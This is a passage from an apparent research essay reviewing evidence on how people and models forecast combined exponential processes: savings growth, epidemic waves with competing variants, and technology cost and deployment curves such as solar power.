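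On one question of this type, 74% of participants gave the high interest rate too little weight. This is one of the few experiments in which people had to judge a sum of exponentials, but it can't show that they have trouble with the sum itself, because someone who extended each account in a straight line and then added the two correctly would also arrive at $1,760. To separate the errors, researchers would need the same person's estimate for each account.

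Regular saving also combines several growing amounts, because each contribution earns interest for a different length of time. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019), a working paper from the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, compared regular saving with a single deposit. The researchers asked 77 people, recruited for a television programme about money, what €1,000 would be worth at 5% interest, and what they would have if they paid in €1,000 every year. After 20 years, the median answer was 84% of the correct amount for the single deposit and 60% for regular saving. After 40 years of regular saving, it was 34%.

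For regular saving, those percentages mean median answers of about €21,000 after 20 years and €43,000 after 40, compared with correct answers of €34,719 and €126,840. Savers would have paid in €20,000 and €40,000, so the typical participant seems to have added up the contributions and left out nearly all the interest. But for the single deposit, the median answer did include simple interest. Leaving out the interest therefore looks like an error people make when they have to handle two processes at once, although medians can hide a mixture of strategies.

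McGowan and colleagues reach a somewhat different conclusion: people also fail to add up the contributions. They base this on a second experiment, in which 96 Dublin consumers compared someone who starts saving early with someone who starts late. Some participants had to say how much more the late starter must save to catch up, and 74% of their answers underestimated growth with regular saving, compared with 67% for a single deposit. Others saw the amounts and had to say how late the second person could start. For them, the shares were 59% and 55%.

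The argument that people fail to add up contributions is based on comparing savers who start at different ages. By age 65, someone who starts at 55 instead of 45 has made half as many contributions, while someone who starts at 35 instead of 25 has made only a quarter fewer. The extra underestimation for regular saving was greater when savers had fewer years left until retirement, as one would expect if people neglect contributions. Levy and Tasoff found more direct evidence of the same failure. A third of the answers to their questions about regular saving were less than the sum of the contributions, even before interest.

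It is unclear whether the extra work also worsens exponential growth bias. If it did, regular saving should have caused more additional trouble at the higher interest rate than at the lower one. In the Dublin experiment, this happened when people estimated amounts, but the opposite happened when they estimated starting ages.

McGowan and colleagues also put the questions to 39 people at a conference on economics and psychology, most of them academic researchers. The experts had 30 seconds for each answer and no calculator. Their median estimates after 30 years were €4,500 for the single deposit, against a true €4,322, and €75,000 for regular saving, against €69,761. So the combination did not produce a systematic error in this group. Individual experts were much less reliable than the median: for the single deposit, a quarter of them guessed less than 58% of the right amount and another quarter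 guessed more than 3.9 times it. They knew about compound interest and were given the interest rate, which made their task easier than most professional forecasting.

### The effect of lowering a growth rate

In one experiment, Schonger and Sele compared people's judgements of the parts with their judgement of the combination. Swiss students estimated how an outbreak of 974 cases would grow at a fast and at a slow rate. They also estimated how many infections a policy would prevent in 30 days if it lowered daily growth from 26% to 9%.

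The correct answer is 986,330. The students' median answer was 8,600, and 94% guessed too low, compared with 90% on the plain question about 26% growth. Straight-line growth at both rates would have given a difference of about 5,000. Students who learned the doubling times instead of the growth rates did better again, with a median answer of 82,000. Still, 87% of them guessed too low, compared with 67% on the plain question about fast growth.

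A wrong answer about the policy's effect could carry over from errors on the single curves. *Intuition and exponential growth* tests this by subtracting each student's estimate for slow growth from their estimate for fast growth, then comparing the difference with the number of cases they expected the policy to prevent. The two matched exactly for 23% of students in the growth-rate group and 15% in the doubling-time group. Among the rest, 75% and 66% respectively expected the policy to prevent fewer cases than their own estimates implied. This is an error in combining the curves, because the comparison already allows for each student's bias on each one.

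The median answers give a rough idea of how much error combining the curves adds, though subtracting medians isn't the same as taking the median difference. The growth-rate group's median estimates for the separate curves were 15,000 and 5,000 cases, which implies 10,000 cases prevented, not far from the 8,600 they gave. Nearly all of their very large error came from misjudging the single curves. The doubling-time group's separate estimates imply about 241,000 cases prevented, almost three times the 82,000 they gave. So the additional error seems to have mattered more for people who judged the single curves fairly well.

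Answering the separate questions first made students more coherent. Schonger and Sele put the questions in random order and estimated the ratio of a student's answer about the policy to the difference between the student's other two answers, which would be 1 for a coherent student.

| | Policy question first | Separate curves first |
|---|---|---|
| Told the growth rates | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Told the doubling times | 0.14 | 0.81 |

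The exact figures deserve caution. Each comes from 50 or fewer students, and the calculation left out anyone who expected the policy to prevent more cases than they had forecast without it, which lowers the fractions. Even so, the order of the questions clearly mattered. Students who judged the policy without first estimating the two outcomes seem not to have worked those outcomes out for themselves.

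A question by Levy and Tasoff suggests that people also miss chances to simplify a comparison. They asked how much money growing for ten periods would match a given sum growing for nine at the same rate. Nine periods cancel out, so only one period's growth matters. Most people can do that calculation, so even those with exponential growth bias should have answered correctly if they spotted the simplification. Only 19% answered correctly, and 67% erred in the direction the bias predicts.

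### Systems in which each part affects the other

So far the growth rates have been fixed in advance or random. In a coupled system, the size of one quantity changes the growth rate of another, which in turn affects the first. Psychologists have studied such systems mostly by asking people to control them.

In the rabbits-and-foxes task, participants try to bring two populations into balance and keep them there. The usual equations for predators and prey, named after Lotka and Volterra, are

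dR/dt = aR − bRF

dF/dt = cRF − kF

where R is the number of rabbits and F the number of foxes. The rabbits' growth rate is a − bF, so it depends on the foxes and not on how many rabbits there are. Suppose rabbits would multiply by 20% a season if left alone and each fox eats 1% of them. The rabbit population then holds steady at 20 foxes, whether it numbers 500 or 5,000. Anyone who wants to stabilise the rabbits has to get the foxes right, and the number of foxes holds steady only at a particular number of rabbits. This indirect reasoning does not come naturally.

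Jensen and Brehmer (2003), in *Understanding and control of a simple dynamic system*, examined how 15 psychology undergraduates reasoned about such a system and what strategies they used. About half of lay participants have typically succeeded at the rabbits-and-foxes task in experiments, mostly by trial and error, and hints have not helped. Becker and Leopold-Wildburger used a similar two-population problem, hoping to learn about economic stabilisation.

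The interaction makes this task difficult, because a person who understood each population in isolation would still not know how to balance them. But controlling a system is different from forecasting it. Participants can adjust their actions as they see the results, so they may succeed without being able to predict either curve. Others may understand the direction of every effect and still fail because they act too late. A closer test of forecasting would show people the history of both populations and ask them to predict what comes next, without letting them intervene.

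Some experiments also include delays. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, used a simple simulation to test economic theories of investment, which assume that managers understand their economy well enough to foresee what may happen and can solve the resulting problem in the time available. In his related work on a simulated supply chain, participants managed their stocks badly because they started from unsuitable reference points and misjudged time lags. In another experiment, people managed a new product, and a naive fixed policy beat them in 87% of cases. These results suggest that people handle feedback poorly, but the tasks combine delay, accumulation and feedback, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the failure.

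The simulations of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner show even less about how people combine growth rates. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) describes scenarios in which participants managed a small town, an ecological or economic system, or a developing country, and had to look for information and plan under uncertainty. Dörner and Güss later used simulations of a chocolate company, a tribe of semi-nomads in the Sahel and a series of wildfires to classify people's errors. These tasks come closest to the interacting processes that a real forecaster faces, but this makes it hard to tell why a participant failed. A participant who ruins the simulated town may have misjudged an interaction, neglected to gather information, or pursued the wrong goal.

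Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's commentary on Dörner's later book of the same name, also objects that it is unclear how the simulations of towns and countries determined the results of participants' actions. This gave the experimenters considerable room to influence which behaviour succeeded. The commentary treats these studies as exploratory and gives more weight to the book's other experiments, in which people predicted or controlled simple systems with clearly defined behaviour.

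## How did forecasters cope with overlapping processes in epidemics?

Like the laboratory simulations, an epidemic combines growth, delay and feedback. But no experimenter chooses its rules, and forecasters can use any data and software they like. During the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 mpox outbreak, several research groups collected people's forecasts and later scored them. Most groups asked only about totals, such as cases or deaths. Their studies therefore test how well people forecast the result of interacting processes, but rarely show whether an error came from misjudging one process or from combining them.

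### The processes behind a case count

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. Infections increase when R is above 1 and decrease when it is below 1. How fast they change also depends on the time between one infection and the next. If that time is five days, growth of 12% a day corresponds to an R of about 1.12⁵ = 1.76, and a fall of 5% a day to about 0.95⁵ = 0.77.

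In the simplest epidemic models,

R = β · D · S

where β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, D is the number of days a person stays infectious, and S is the share of the population that is still susceptible. Every infection reduces S for a while, so fast growth eventually undermines itself. People who see cases rising may stay at home, which reduces β. A new strain can raise β by spreading more easily, or raise S by infecting people who were immune to the old one.

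Reported cases differ from infections because many infections go undetected and the rest take days to enter the statistics. *COVID-19 pandemic dynamics in South Africa and epidemiological characteristics of three variants* reconstructs how these processes combined and estimates that only about 4% to 6% of infections in Gauteng, the country's most populous province, were reported in each wave. Nationally, the Omicron variant was about 94% more transmissible than the original virus and overcame about 54% of the immunity people had built up by then. A forecaster who knew about only one of these two changes would have expected a much smaller wave.

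### A rising strain behind a falling total

Suppose an old strain causes 10,000 cases a day and falls by 5% daily, while a new strain causes 100 cases a day and rises by 12% daily. The total on day t is

total(t) = 10,000 · 0.95^t + 100 · 1.12^t

| Day | Old strain | New strain | Total | New strain's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 | 1% |
| 14 | 4,880 | 490 | 5,370 | 9% |
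| 23 | 3,070 | 1,360 | 4,430 | 31% |
| 28 | 2,380 | 2,390 | 4,770 | 50% |
| 46 | 940 | 18,370 | 19,310 | 95% |

The total falls for about 23 days, to about 4,400 cases, then climbs to about 19,000 by day 46. In the week to day 14, it drops by a quarter. Continuing that trend gives about 1,400 cases on day 46, too low by a factor of 14. A forecaster without exponential growth bias could still make this error, because even a perfect extrapolation of the total's recent growth rate would miss the turn.

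The total starts to rise when the new strain's 12% daily growth adds more cases than the old strain's 5% daily decline removes, which happens once the new strain's share of cases passes 0.05 / 0.17, or 29%. The ratio of new-strain to old-strain cases gives much earlier warning, because it grows by a constant 18% a day from the beginning, doubling every 4.2 days, even while the total is still falling.

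Keyfitz found a link between a total's growth rate and the variance of its parts' growth rates. In *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth*, Figgins and Bedford derive a similar link for virus variants. In the example, the total's growth rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points a day at first but by about 0.7 points a day when the strains are equally common, so most of the change comes late and happens quickly.

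Small errors about the new strain also affect the size of the wave more than the date of the turn. If the new strain grew by 10% a day instead of 12%, the total would reach its low point on day 27, only four days later. But on day 46 it would be about 9,000, less than half the total with 12% growth.

### How models separate the strains

Laboratories can sequence a sample of positive tests to find out which strain caused each infection. Multiplying the number of cases by each strain's share of the sample gives a separate curve for each strain. Yamana et al. (2024) used 1,157 samples from residents to do this for Philadelphia, where Omicron replaced Delta in late 2021. They then fitted a model in which the two strains compete because infection with either makes a person immune to both.

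Figgins and Bedford, in *Inferring variant-specific effective reproduction numbers from combined case and sequencing data*, estimate an R for each variant. Their model starts with a number of infections for each variant, generates new infections from that variant's R, and fits the sum across variants to the reported cases. The sequenced samples determine each variant's share of the total. A single R for all cases is effectively an average over the variants. In the two-strain example, with five days between infections, that average would be about 0.86 on day 14, so the epidemic would appear to be dying out even though the new strain's R is 1.76.

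Applied to 34 US states, the model showed Delta growing rapidly in May 2021, before this growth was visible in total case counts. Figgins and Bedford argue that the coming epidemic should have been clear at the time. However, their published estimates use data up to March 2022. A forecaster in May 2021 would have had fewer samples and been less certain whether Delta's advantage would last.

Delays are especially harmful here. If sequencing results took ten days to arrive, a forecaster on day 23 of the example would see the new strain at 8% of cases when it had already reached 31%. A growing share can also mislead, because a strain whose infections are falling still gains share if the other strain's infections are falling faster.

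Separate curves also don't show how long each growth rate will last. Yamana et al. tested 1,008 combinations of settings and found that a high transmission rate with few susceptible people could reproduce the Philadelphia outbreak about as well as a low rate with many. Early growth depends mainly on the transmission rate multiplied by the share of people who are susceptible, but the size of the wave also depends on that share itself. Suppose R starts at 1.5 in two cities, with 30% of people susceptible in one and 60% in the other. Cases grow at the same rate at first, but in the simplest model the wave eventually infects about 17% of the first city's population and 35% of the second's.

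Forecasts also depend on why a new variant has an advantage. Figgins and Bedford compare a variant that transmits 20% more easily with one that can infect 30% of the people who are immune to the old variant. The second spreads faster once more than 40% of the population has that immunity. In their simulations, variants that started with the same advantage lost it at different speeds, which could substantially change the predicted number of infections.

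Models can still forecast well if their estimates of immunity and transmissibility are good. The South African model accurately predicted the rest of the Delta and Omicron waves in most of the nine provinces, using data that stopped one or two weeks before each peak. The researchers made these predictions afterwards, though, so they show only what the available case data could support.

### Forecasts at the start of an outbreak

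In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 lay people to forecast the number of COVID-19 deaths and infections in the UK by the end of that year, and how many of every 1,000 infected people would die (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Since deaths equal infections times the fatality rate, the medians give a rough check of whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. The last row of the table multiplies the two rows above it.

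| | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of lay people | All lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, direct forecast | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths implied by the two components | 75,346 | 38,000 | 24,000 | 10,000 |

All groups underestimated deaths, as expected from experiments on case counts. Lay people underestimated infections by a factor of about 25 and overestimated the fatality rate by a factor of more than three, so the two errors partly cancelled. Their direct forecast of deaths was more accurate than the total implied by those two estimates. The experts came much closer on both infections and the fatality rate, and their implied total was slightly more accurate than their direct forecast.

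Multiplying medians doesn't show whether any individual's forecasts were consistent with each other. The number of infections used as the outcome is also an estimate, which Recchia and colleagues calculated by dividing recorded deaths by an estimated fatality rate. Despite these limits, the lay forecasts suggest that a forecast of a total can be only moderately wrong even when the forecasts of its parts are much further off.

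Participants were also overconfident. Each gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but for deaths, only 36% of experts' ranges and 10% of lay people's did. Nobody could know in April what restrictions the government would impose by December, or how people would behave, so much wider ranges would have been sensible.

Other early forecasts were also too low. Recchia and colleagues cite a survey of lay people in Germany in mid-March 2020, in which deaths passed the median forecast for the end of the year after just 16 days. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), McAndrew and Reich surveyed specialists in modelling infectious diseases 13 times between February and May 2020. These experts routinely underestimated the number of reported cases, according to a later paper on mpox by McAndrew and another group.

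*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,275 forecasts by 442 people on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Between May and July 2022, participants forecast quantities such as the total number of cases in Europe and the number of countries with at least one case. Individual forecasts were mostly too low until shortly before the outcome. The value people considered most likely tended to follow the latest reported number.

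But the combined forecast did better than three simple models at two to eight weeks ahead. One model assumed no trend, another a linear trend, and the third a constant doubling time. At one week ahead, only the no-trend model did better than the human forecasters. McAndrew and colleagues chose these models to represent ways people might think about the future, not as serious attempts to predict mpox, so beating them is a modest achievement. But it shows that forecasts can be too low and still be more accurate than simple extrapolation.

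People also did better on questions where they entered their forecast on a logarithmic scale, especially two and three weeks ahead. This may have been accidental, because a range that looks symmetrical on a logarithmic scale has a long tail of high values on an ordinary one, and the true numbers often fell in that tail. McAndrew and colleagues suspect that some participants did not intend to give high values so much weight. The researchers also didn't assign the scales at random, so the questions with a logarithmic scale may have differed in other ways. The questions were about totals, so the forecasts can't be used to tell how people thought about the underlying processes.

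### Missing the turn

The accuracy of a forecast during an epidemic depends heavily on whether growth is about to reverse. If R suddenly drops from 1.3 to 0.8, with five days between successive infections, a forecaster who keeps R at 1.3 expects cases to double in two weeks, but they fall by nearly half. The forecast is almost four times too high, even though 1.3 was correct until the drop.

This happened in Germany in November 2020. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) collected weekly forecasts from 32 researchers and volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. It compared the group's combined forecast with the paper's own epidemic models and with an ensemble (combination) of other teams' models from the German and Polish Forecast Hub.

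Before German cases peaked, both the human forecasters and the ensemble forecast too few. Neither the people nor the models predicted that cases would stop rising, so all of them overshot, and the model that assumed a constant R overshot most. The human forecasters adapted fastest, possibly because they knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November and the stricter testing criteria introduced on 11 November. When growth returned in December, every method forecast too few cases.

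Bosse and colleagues compared overall accuracy using a score that penalises forecasts for being far from the outcome and for giving unnecessarily wide ranges, so lower scores are better. Two weeks ahead, the human forecasts of cases scored 11% lower than the ensemble, while the constant-R model scored 40% higher. For deaths, the human forecasts scored 26% higher than the ensemble. The researchers suggest that people are good at anticipating changes that are hard to model, but struggle to work out how today's cases translate into deaths several weeks later.

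That explanation bears directly on how people combine processes, since deaths depend on earlier cases, the delay and the fatality rate. But the evidence for it is thin, because the median number of participants per forecast was six and the score for deaths covered only the period from December. A later British study did not find the same pattern. People's direct forecasts of deaths two weeks ahead scored better than the ensemble, with scores 11% lower on ordinary numbers and 1% lower after a logarithmic transformation. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* nevertheless describes that study as another in which people did worse than models on deaths.

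People were also overconfident about cases. Ranges that should have contained half of the German and Polish outcomes contained 36% of them two weeks ahead and only 5% four weeks ahead. A forecaster who keeps the same narrow range for longer forecasts is treating the current growth rate as much more certain than it is.

*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) concludes that combined human forecasts often outperform computational models. The German and Polish results support this for forecasts of cases. However, most of the human advantage at the German peak came from correcting the forecast sooner, so the results don't suggest that people can predict a turning point.

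### The British peak of July 2021

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts from 90 participants between May and August 2021, while Delta was spreading and the government was lifting restrictions. The forecasters missed the peak in cases. They could forecast cases directly or forecast R and have a model calculate cases from it, and the two methods predicted cases with similar accuracy.

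At first, both people and models forecast too few cases. Cases peaked on 17 July, and for the next three weeks the forecasts were far too high. The forecasts made on 19 July for 31 July contributed most to the total error. They were reasonable in one respect, because the last restrictions ended that day, so both the trend and the news were reasons to expect further growth.

The immediate error was in forecasting Delta's own growth rate, and one strain replacing another does not explain it. As a faster-growing strain takes over, the growth rate of total cases should rise, as in the two-strain example, so total cases could fall only if something reduced Delta's growth. If growing immunity or more cautious behaviour caused the reversal, forecasters got the growth rate wrong because they missed an interaction between the epidemic and the population.

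Missing or changing data may also have contributed to the error. More people had started using the health service's COVID-19 app, which probably affected reported cases, and the European Football Championship probably shifted infections towards younger people. Bosse and colleagues mention these influences but do not estimate how much of the error each caused. That can't be worked out from the forecasts either, because participants didn't forecast immunity, behaviour and testing separately.

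Forecasters also had difficulty with deaths. After cases peaked, they expected deaths to fall a few weeks later, but deaths kept rising slowly. The error here seems to have come from how they linked the two curves. They had a sensible rule based on the delay between infection and death, but the relationship between cases and deaths was changing. Vaccination and earlier infections protected people more against severe illness than against infection, and the age of those infected was shifting.

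Whether people or models did better on British cases depends on the score used. Two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast scored 5% worse than the European Forecast Hub's ensemble on raw case counts, but 9% better after a logarithmic transformation. Raw counts give most weight to the peak, where people forecast even more cases than the ensemble did. The logarithmic score gives more weight to the earlier growth, which the ensemble underestimated more than people did. A health service planning beds may care most about absolute numbers, but the logarithmic score is better for judging whether someone understood the growth rate.

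### Omicron replaces Delta

In late 2021, forecasters on Metaculus answered questions about both the new Omicron strain and the total number of cases. Omicron's arrival is therefore one of the few real events where one can compare forecasts of a component with forecasts of the whole.

The component forecasts started too low but improved quickly. From late November to mid-December, the estimate of Omicron's growth advantage over Delta rose from 20% or less to 30%, compared with an actual figure of 37%. If these are differences in daily growth rates, a variant would go from 1% to half of cases in about 23 days with a 20% advantage and about 12 days with a 37% advantage.

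Forecasts of when Omicron would become dominant in the United States moved from mid-March 2022 to December 2021. On Metaculus, *When will Omicron become the predominant SARS-CoV-2 variant in the U.S.?* (juancambeiro, 2021) lists a community forecast of 22 December and a result of 19 December. The three-day error understates how far off the early forecasts were, because forecasters came close to the right date only as Omicron was taking over.

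Official data were unreliable at the critical time. On 20 December, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Omicron had made up 73% of infections in the week to 18 December. It later revised this to 22.5%, below the original 95% interval of 34% to 95%. Many forecasters on Metaculus had called the first figure implausible.

Arithmetic supports their objection. The CDC had estimated Omicron's share at 12.6% the week before, so Delta's share would have had to fall from 87.4% to 26.8% in seven days. Total cases had not risen dramatically, and if they had stayed level, Delta cases would have had to drop by about 70% in a week. People who considered both strains and the total could therefore reject a figure that might have looked believable for a fast-growing strain on its own.

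Forecasts of the total were less successful. Metaculus and the Virginia Department of Health ran a tournament from November 2021 to March 2022, in which 129 people made 8,355 forecasts about cases, hospital patients and vaccinations in Virginia. The combined forecasts of cases were mostly too low while Omicron was spreading and too high once cases were falling. In the round that began on 3 December, the four- and eight-week forecasts stayed close to the latest case numbers instead of projecting continued exponential growth.

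The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many modelling teams, also underestimated the surge in Virginia. Its average error over the tournament was similar to that of the Metaculus forecast at most horizons. Forecasters using intuitive judgement and teams with epidemic models therefore both had trouble with a new strain whose growth was visible for only a few weeks.

All three possible sources of error seem to have contributed. Forecasters initially underestimated the new strain's growth rate, and sequencing data arrived late and needed large revisions. Some forecasters also seem not to have factored their view of Omicron into their forecasts of total cases. By mid-December the community expected Omicron to have a large growth advantage, yet its forecasts of cases in Virginia remained low.

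The evidence for this last error is only suggestive. The strain questions covered the whole country but the case questions covered only Virginia, and some people answered only one of the two sets. The case questions also set an upper limit on the answers, and actual cases rose above it, so some forecasts could not have been high enough. A clean test would need each person's forecasts for Delta, Omicron and the total, with no upper limit.

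The forecasters predicted the timing of Virginia's peak to within about a week. Cases peaked on 13 January 2022, and the forecasters had expected a mid-January peak since November, before they knew about Omicron. They probably based the date on the previous winter's wave, so its accuracy may have been partly luck. Their forecasts of the peak's size rose from round to round but mostly remained too low.

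The tournament's largest timing error came after the Omicron wave, when cases were falling. In the final round, forecasters were asked when cases would be highest over the next 12 weeks. They chose the start of the period, which would have been right if the decline had continued. But a new form of Omicron, BA.2, was spreading while total cases fell, and cases were highest on the last day of the period, 20 May. The forecast was wrong by 84 days, the largest error the question allowed.

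## How well have forecasters judged technologies driven by several trends?

Many technologies speed up their own growth for a while, whereas an epidemic eventually slows its own because it leaves fewer people to infect. As manufacturers produce more solar panels, they learn to make them more cheaply, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. Forecasters therefore have to judge two curves, cost and deployment, each of which changes the other. Most records of past forecasts show errors in only one of the two, so they rarely show whether forecasters misjudged how cost and deployment affect each other.

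### How deployment and cost affect each other

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, states that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. As a formula,

cost = B · Q^(−w)

where Q is cumulative production, B is a constant and w measures how fast producers learn. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, w is 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) = 0.80. Suppose production has long grown by 30% a year. Cumulative production then also grows by 30%, and each year's cost is 1.3^(−0.32) = 0.92 times the last, a fall of about 8%. If production had long grown by 60% a year, cost would fall by about 14% a year.

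The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production. Both laws describe the same cost curve while production grows at a steady rate, but they diverge when that rate changes. In the table, production has grown by 30% a year until now, cost falls by 20% per doubling, and today's cost is 100.

| Growth of annual production from now on | Fall in cost in the first year | Cost after ten years |
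|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5% | 68 |
| 30% | 8.1% | 43 |
| 60% | 9.6% | 26 |

Extending the old cost trend gives a forecast of 43 in all three cases. That is about two-thirds too high if production speeds up and more than a third too low if it stops growing. Cost falls by a similar amount in the first year of each case, so a forecaster who watches only cost will be late to notice that production growth has changed.

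Cost also affects deployment. Suppose sales would grow by 14.5% a year if cost stayed the same, and each 1% fall in cost raises them by another 1.5%. With continuous growth rates, and ε for the response of sales to cost,

growth of production = growth from other causes / (1 − ε · w)

Here ε · w is about 0.48, so the feedback nearly doubles the continuous growth rate, and production grows by 30% a year. Over ten years, production grows 14-fold, compared with less than 4-fold without the feedback. If ε were above about 3.1, there would be no steady growth rate, and growth would be self-accelerating.

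### How well past cost trends predict later costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for forecasting technology costs on 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted each rule to the earlier data, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules.

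The two laws performed so similarly because production of nearly every technology had grown roughly exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. This doesn't show that deployment is unimportant, because the laws can be told apart only when production growth changes, and Nagy and colleagues had few technologies whose production slowed sharply. Wright's law gives the cost at a given level of production, so forecasting the cost in a given year requires forecasting production first, which can add error.

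One of the six rules made cost depend on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. When two drivers have always grown together, forecasters can't tell from the data how much each contributed, so including both in a model can make its forecasts worse.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect from simple extrapolation. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

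τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead. The second term accounts for 80 of that 100, so the main risk in a long-range forecast based on little data is a wrong growth rate.

Farmer and Lafond tested trend extrapolation on 6,391 cost forecasts for 53 technologies. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted, but they were about twice as large as predicted because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to cluster. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, though few series were long enough to test this. Extrapolation may do worse in practice, because Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies whose costs did not clearly fall over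 the whole period, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude.

### Experts compared with trend models

The best available comparison of expert and model forecasts is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021), which checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely values, and others came from models based on Wright's or Moore's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, even though experts know things that a cost series doesn't contain, such as plans for a new factory or an approaching subsidy cut.

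Both expert and model forecasts still underestimated progress. CMCC, a research centre involved in the study, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues don't claim that models beat experts in general, because the sample is small, no forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and the same policies and markets affected several of the technologies.

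Wind experts made a similar error. Wiser, Rand and colleagues found that the cost of wind energy fell much faster in the five years after a 2015 survey than the surveyed experts had predicted. When they surveyed experts again in 2020, the cost forecasts for 2050 were 50% lower than in 2015. Such a large revision after only five years suggests that the experts should have been far less certain in 2015. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, cite reviews that found the same overconfidence in technology forecasts more widely.

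Experts may also hold back forecasts that sound extreme. Gambhir, a researcher who studies cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting that costs will fall 80% in ten years, although the cost of solar power had fallen that much. An 80% fall over ten years is about 15% a year, close to the rate Wright's law gives when production has grown by 60% a year for a long time.

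Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and others ask experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then convert the ratings into learning rates. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The researchers ran this test after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

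### The record of official solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes long-range scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook*. A review of the editions since 1993 found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar power, according to pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how this happened in one of the main scenarios, which projected that annual installations would stay at about their current level. Installations grew between editions, so each new edition started from a higher level and then projected a flat line again.

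The International Energy Agency (IEA) once forecast that the world would add only 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable capacity a year until 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. In 2025 the world added 800 GW, including 605 GW of solar, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

With constant annual additions, total capacity grows in a straight line. The IEA's analysts can compound a growth rate, so their solar projections may have had a cause other than exponential growth bias, which they resemble. The analysts may have expected support for solar to end, which would make the projections an extreme form of trend damping. Part of the gap between projected and actual capacity also arose because the scenarios assumed certain policies and governments later adopted stronger ones.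 That explanation is less convincing when successive editions all project the same flat annual additions.

Wright's law suggests why such an error might last. If annual production stays flat, the cost in the example falls to 68 in ten years instead of 43. Someone who expects flat installations should therefore expect cost to fall slowly, and a slow fall in cost makes flat installations look plausible, even though both forecasts are wrong. Way et al. (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, argue that energy models made both errors, underestimating the deployment of renewables and overestimating their costs.

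The IEA's shorter-range forecasts have also needed large corrections. Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reports that the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% within six months. The world had just added about 45% more renewable capacity in 2020 than in 2019.

More recently, though, solar growth has slowed. Annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the industry association SolarPower Europe, reported in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*. The association expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in over 20 years. The main reason is a policy change in China, which installs more than half of the world's new solar capacity. Developers there rushed to finish projects before auctions replaced fixed tariffs in mid-2025, and installations then slowed, according to PV Tech's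 *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

In October 2025 the IEA forecast slightly lower installations in 2026 to 2028 and nearly 700 GW in 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Its next forecast, covered in Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026), puts solar additions between 2026 and 2031 at about 3,600 GW, an average of 600 GW a year and almost exactly the 2025 level. SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW in 2030, but it counts more solar in 2025 (664 GW) than the IEA does. It is too early to judge these forecasts, but a flat projection is easier to defend now than when installations were growing by 85% a year.

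### Green hydrogen and direct air capture

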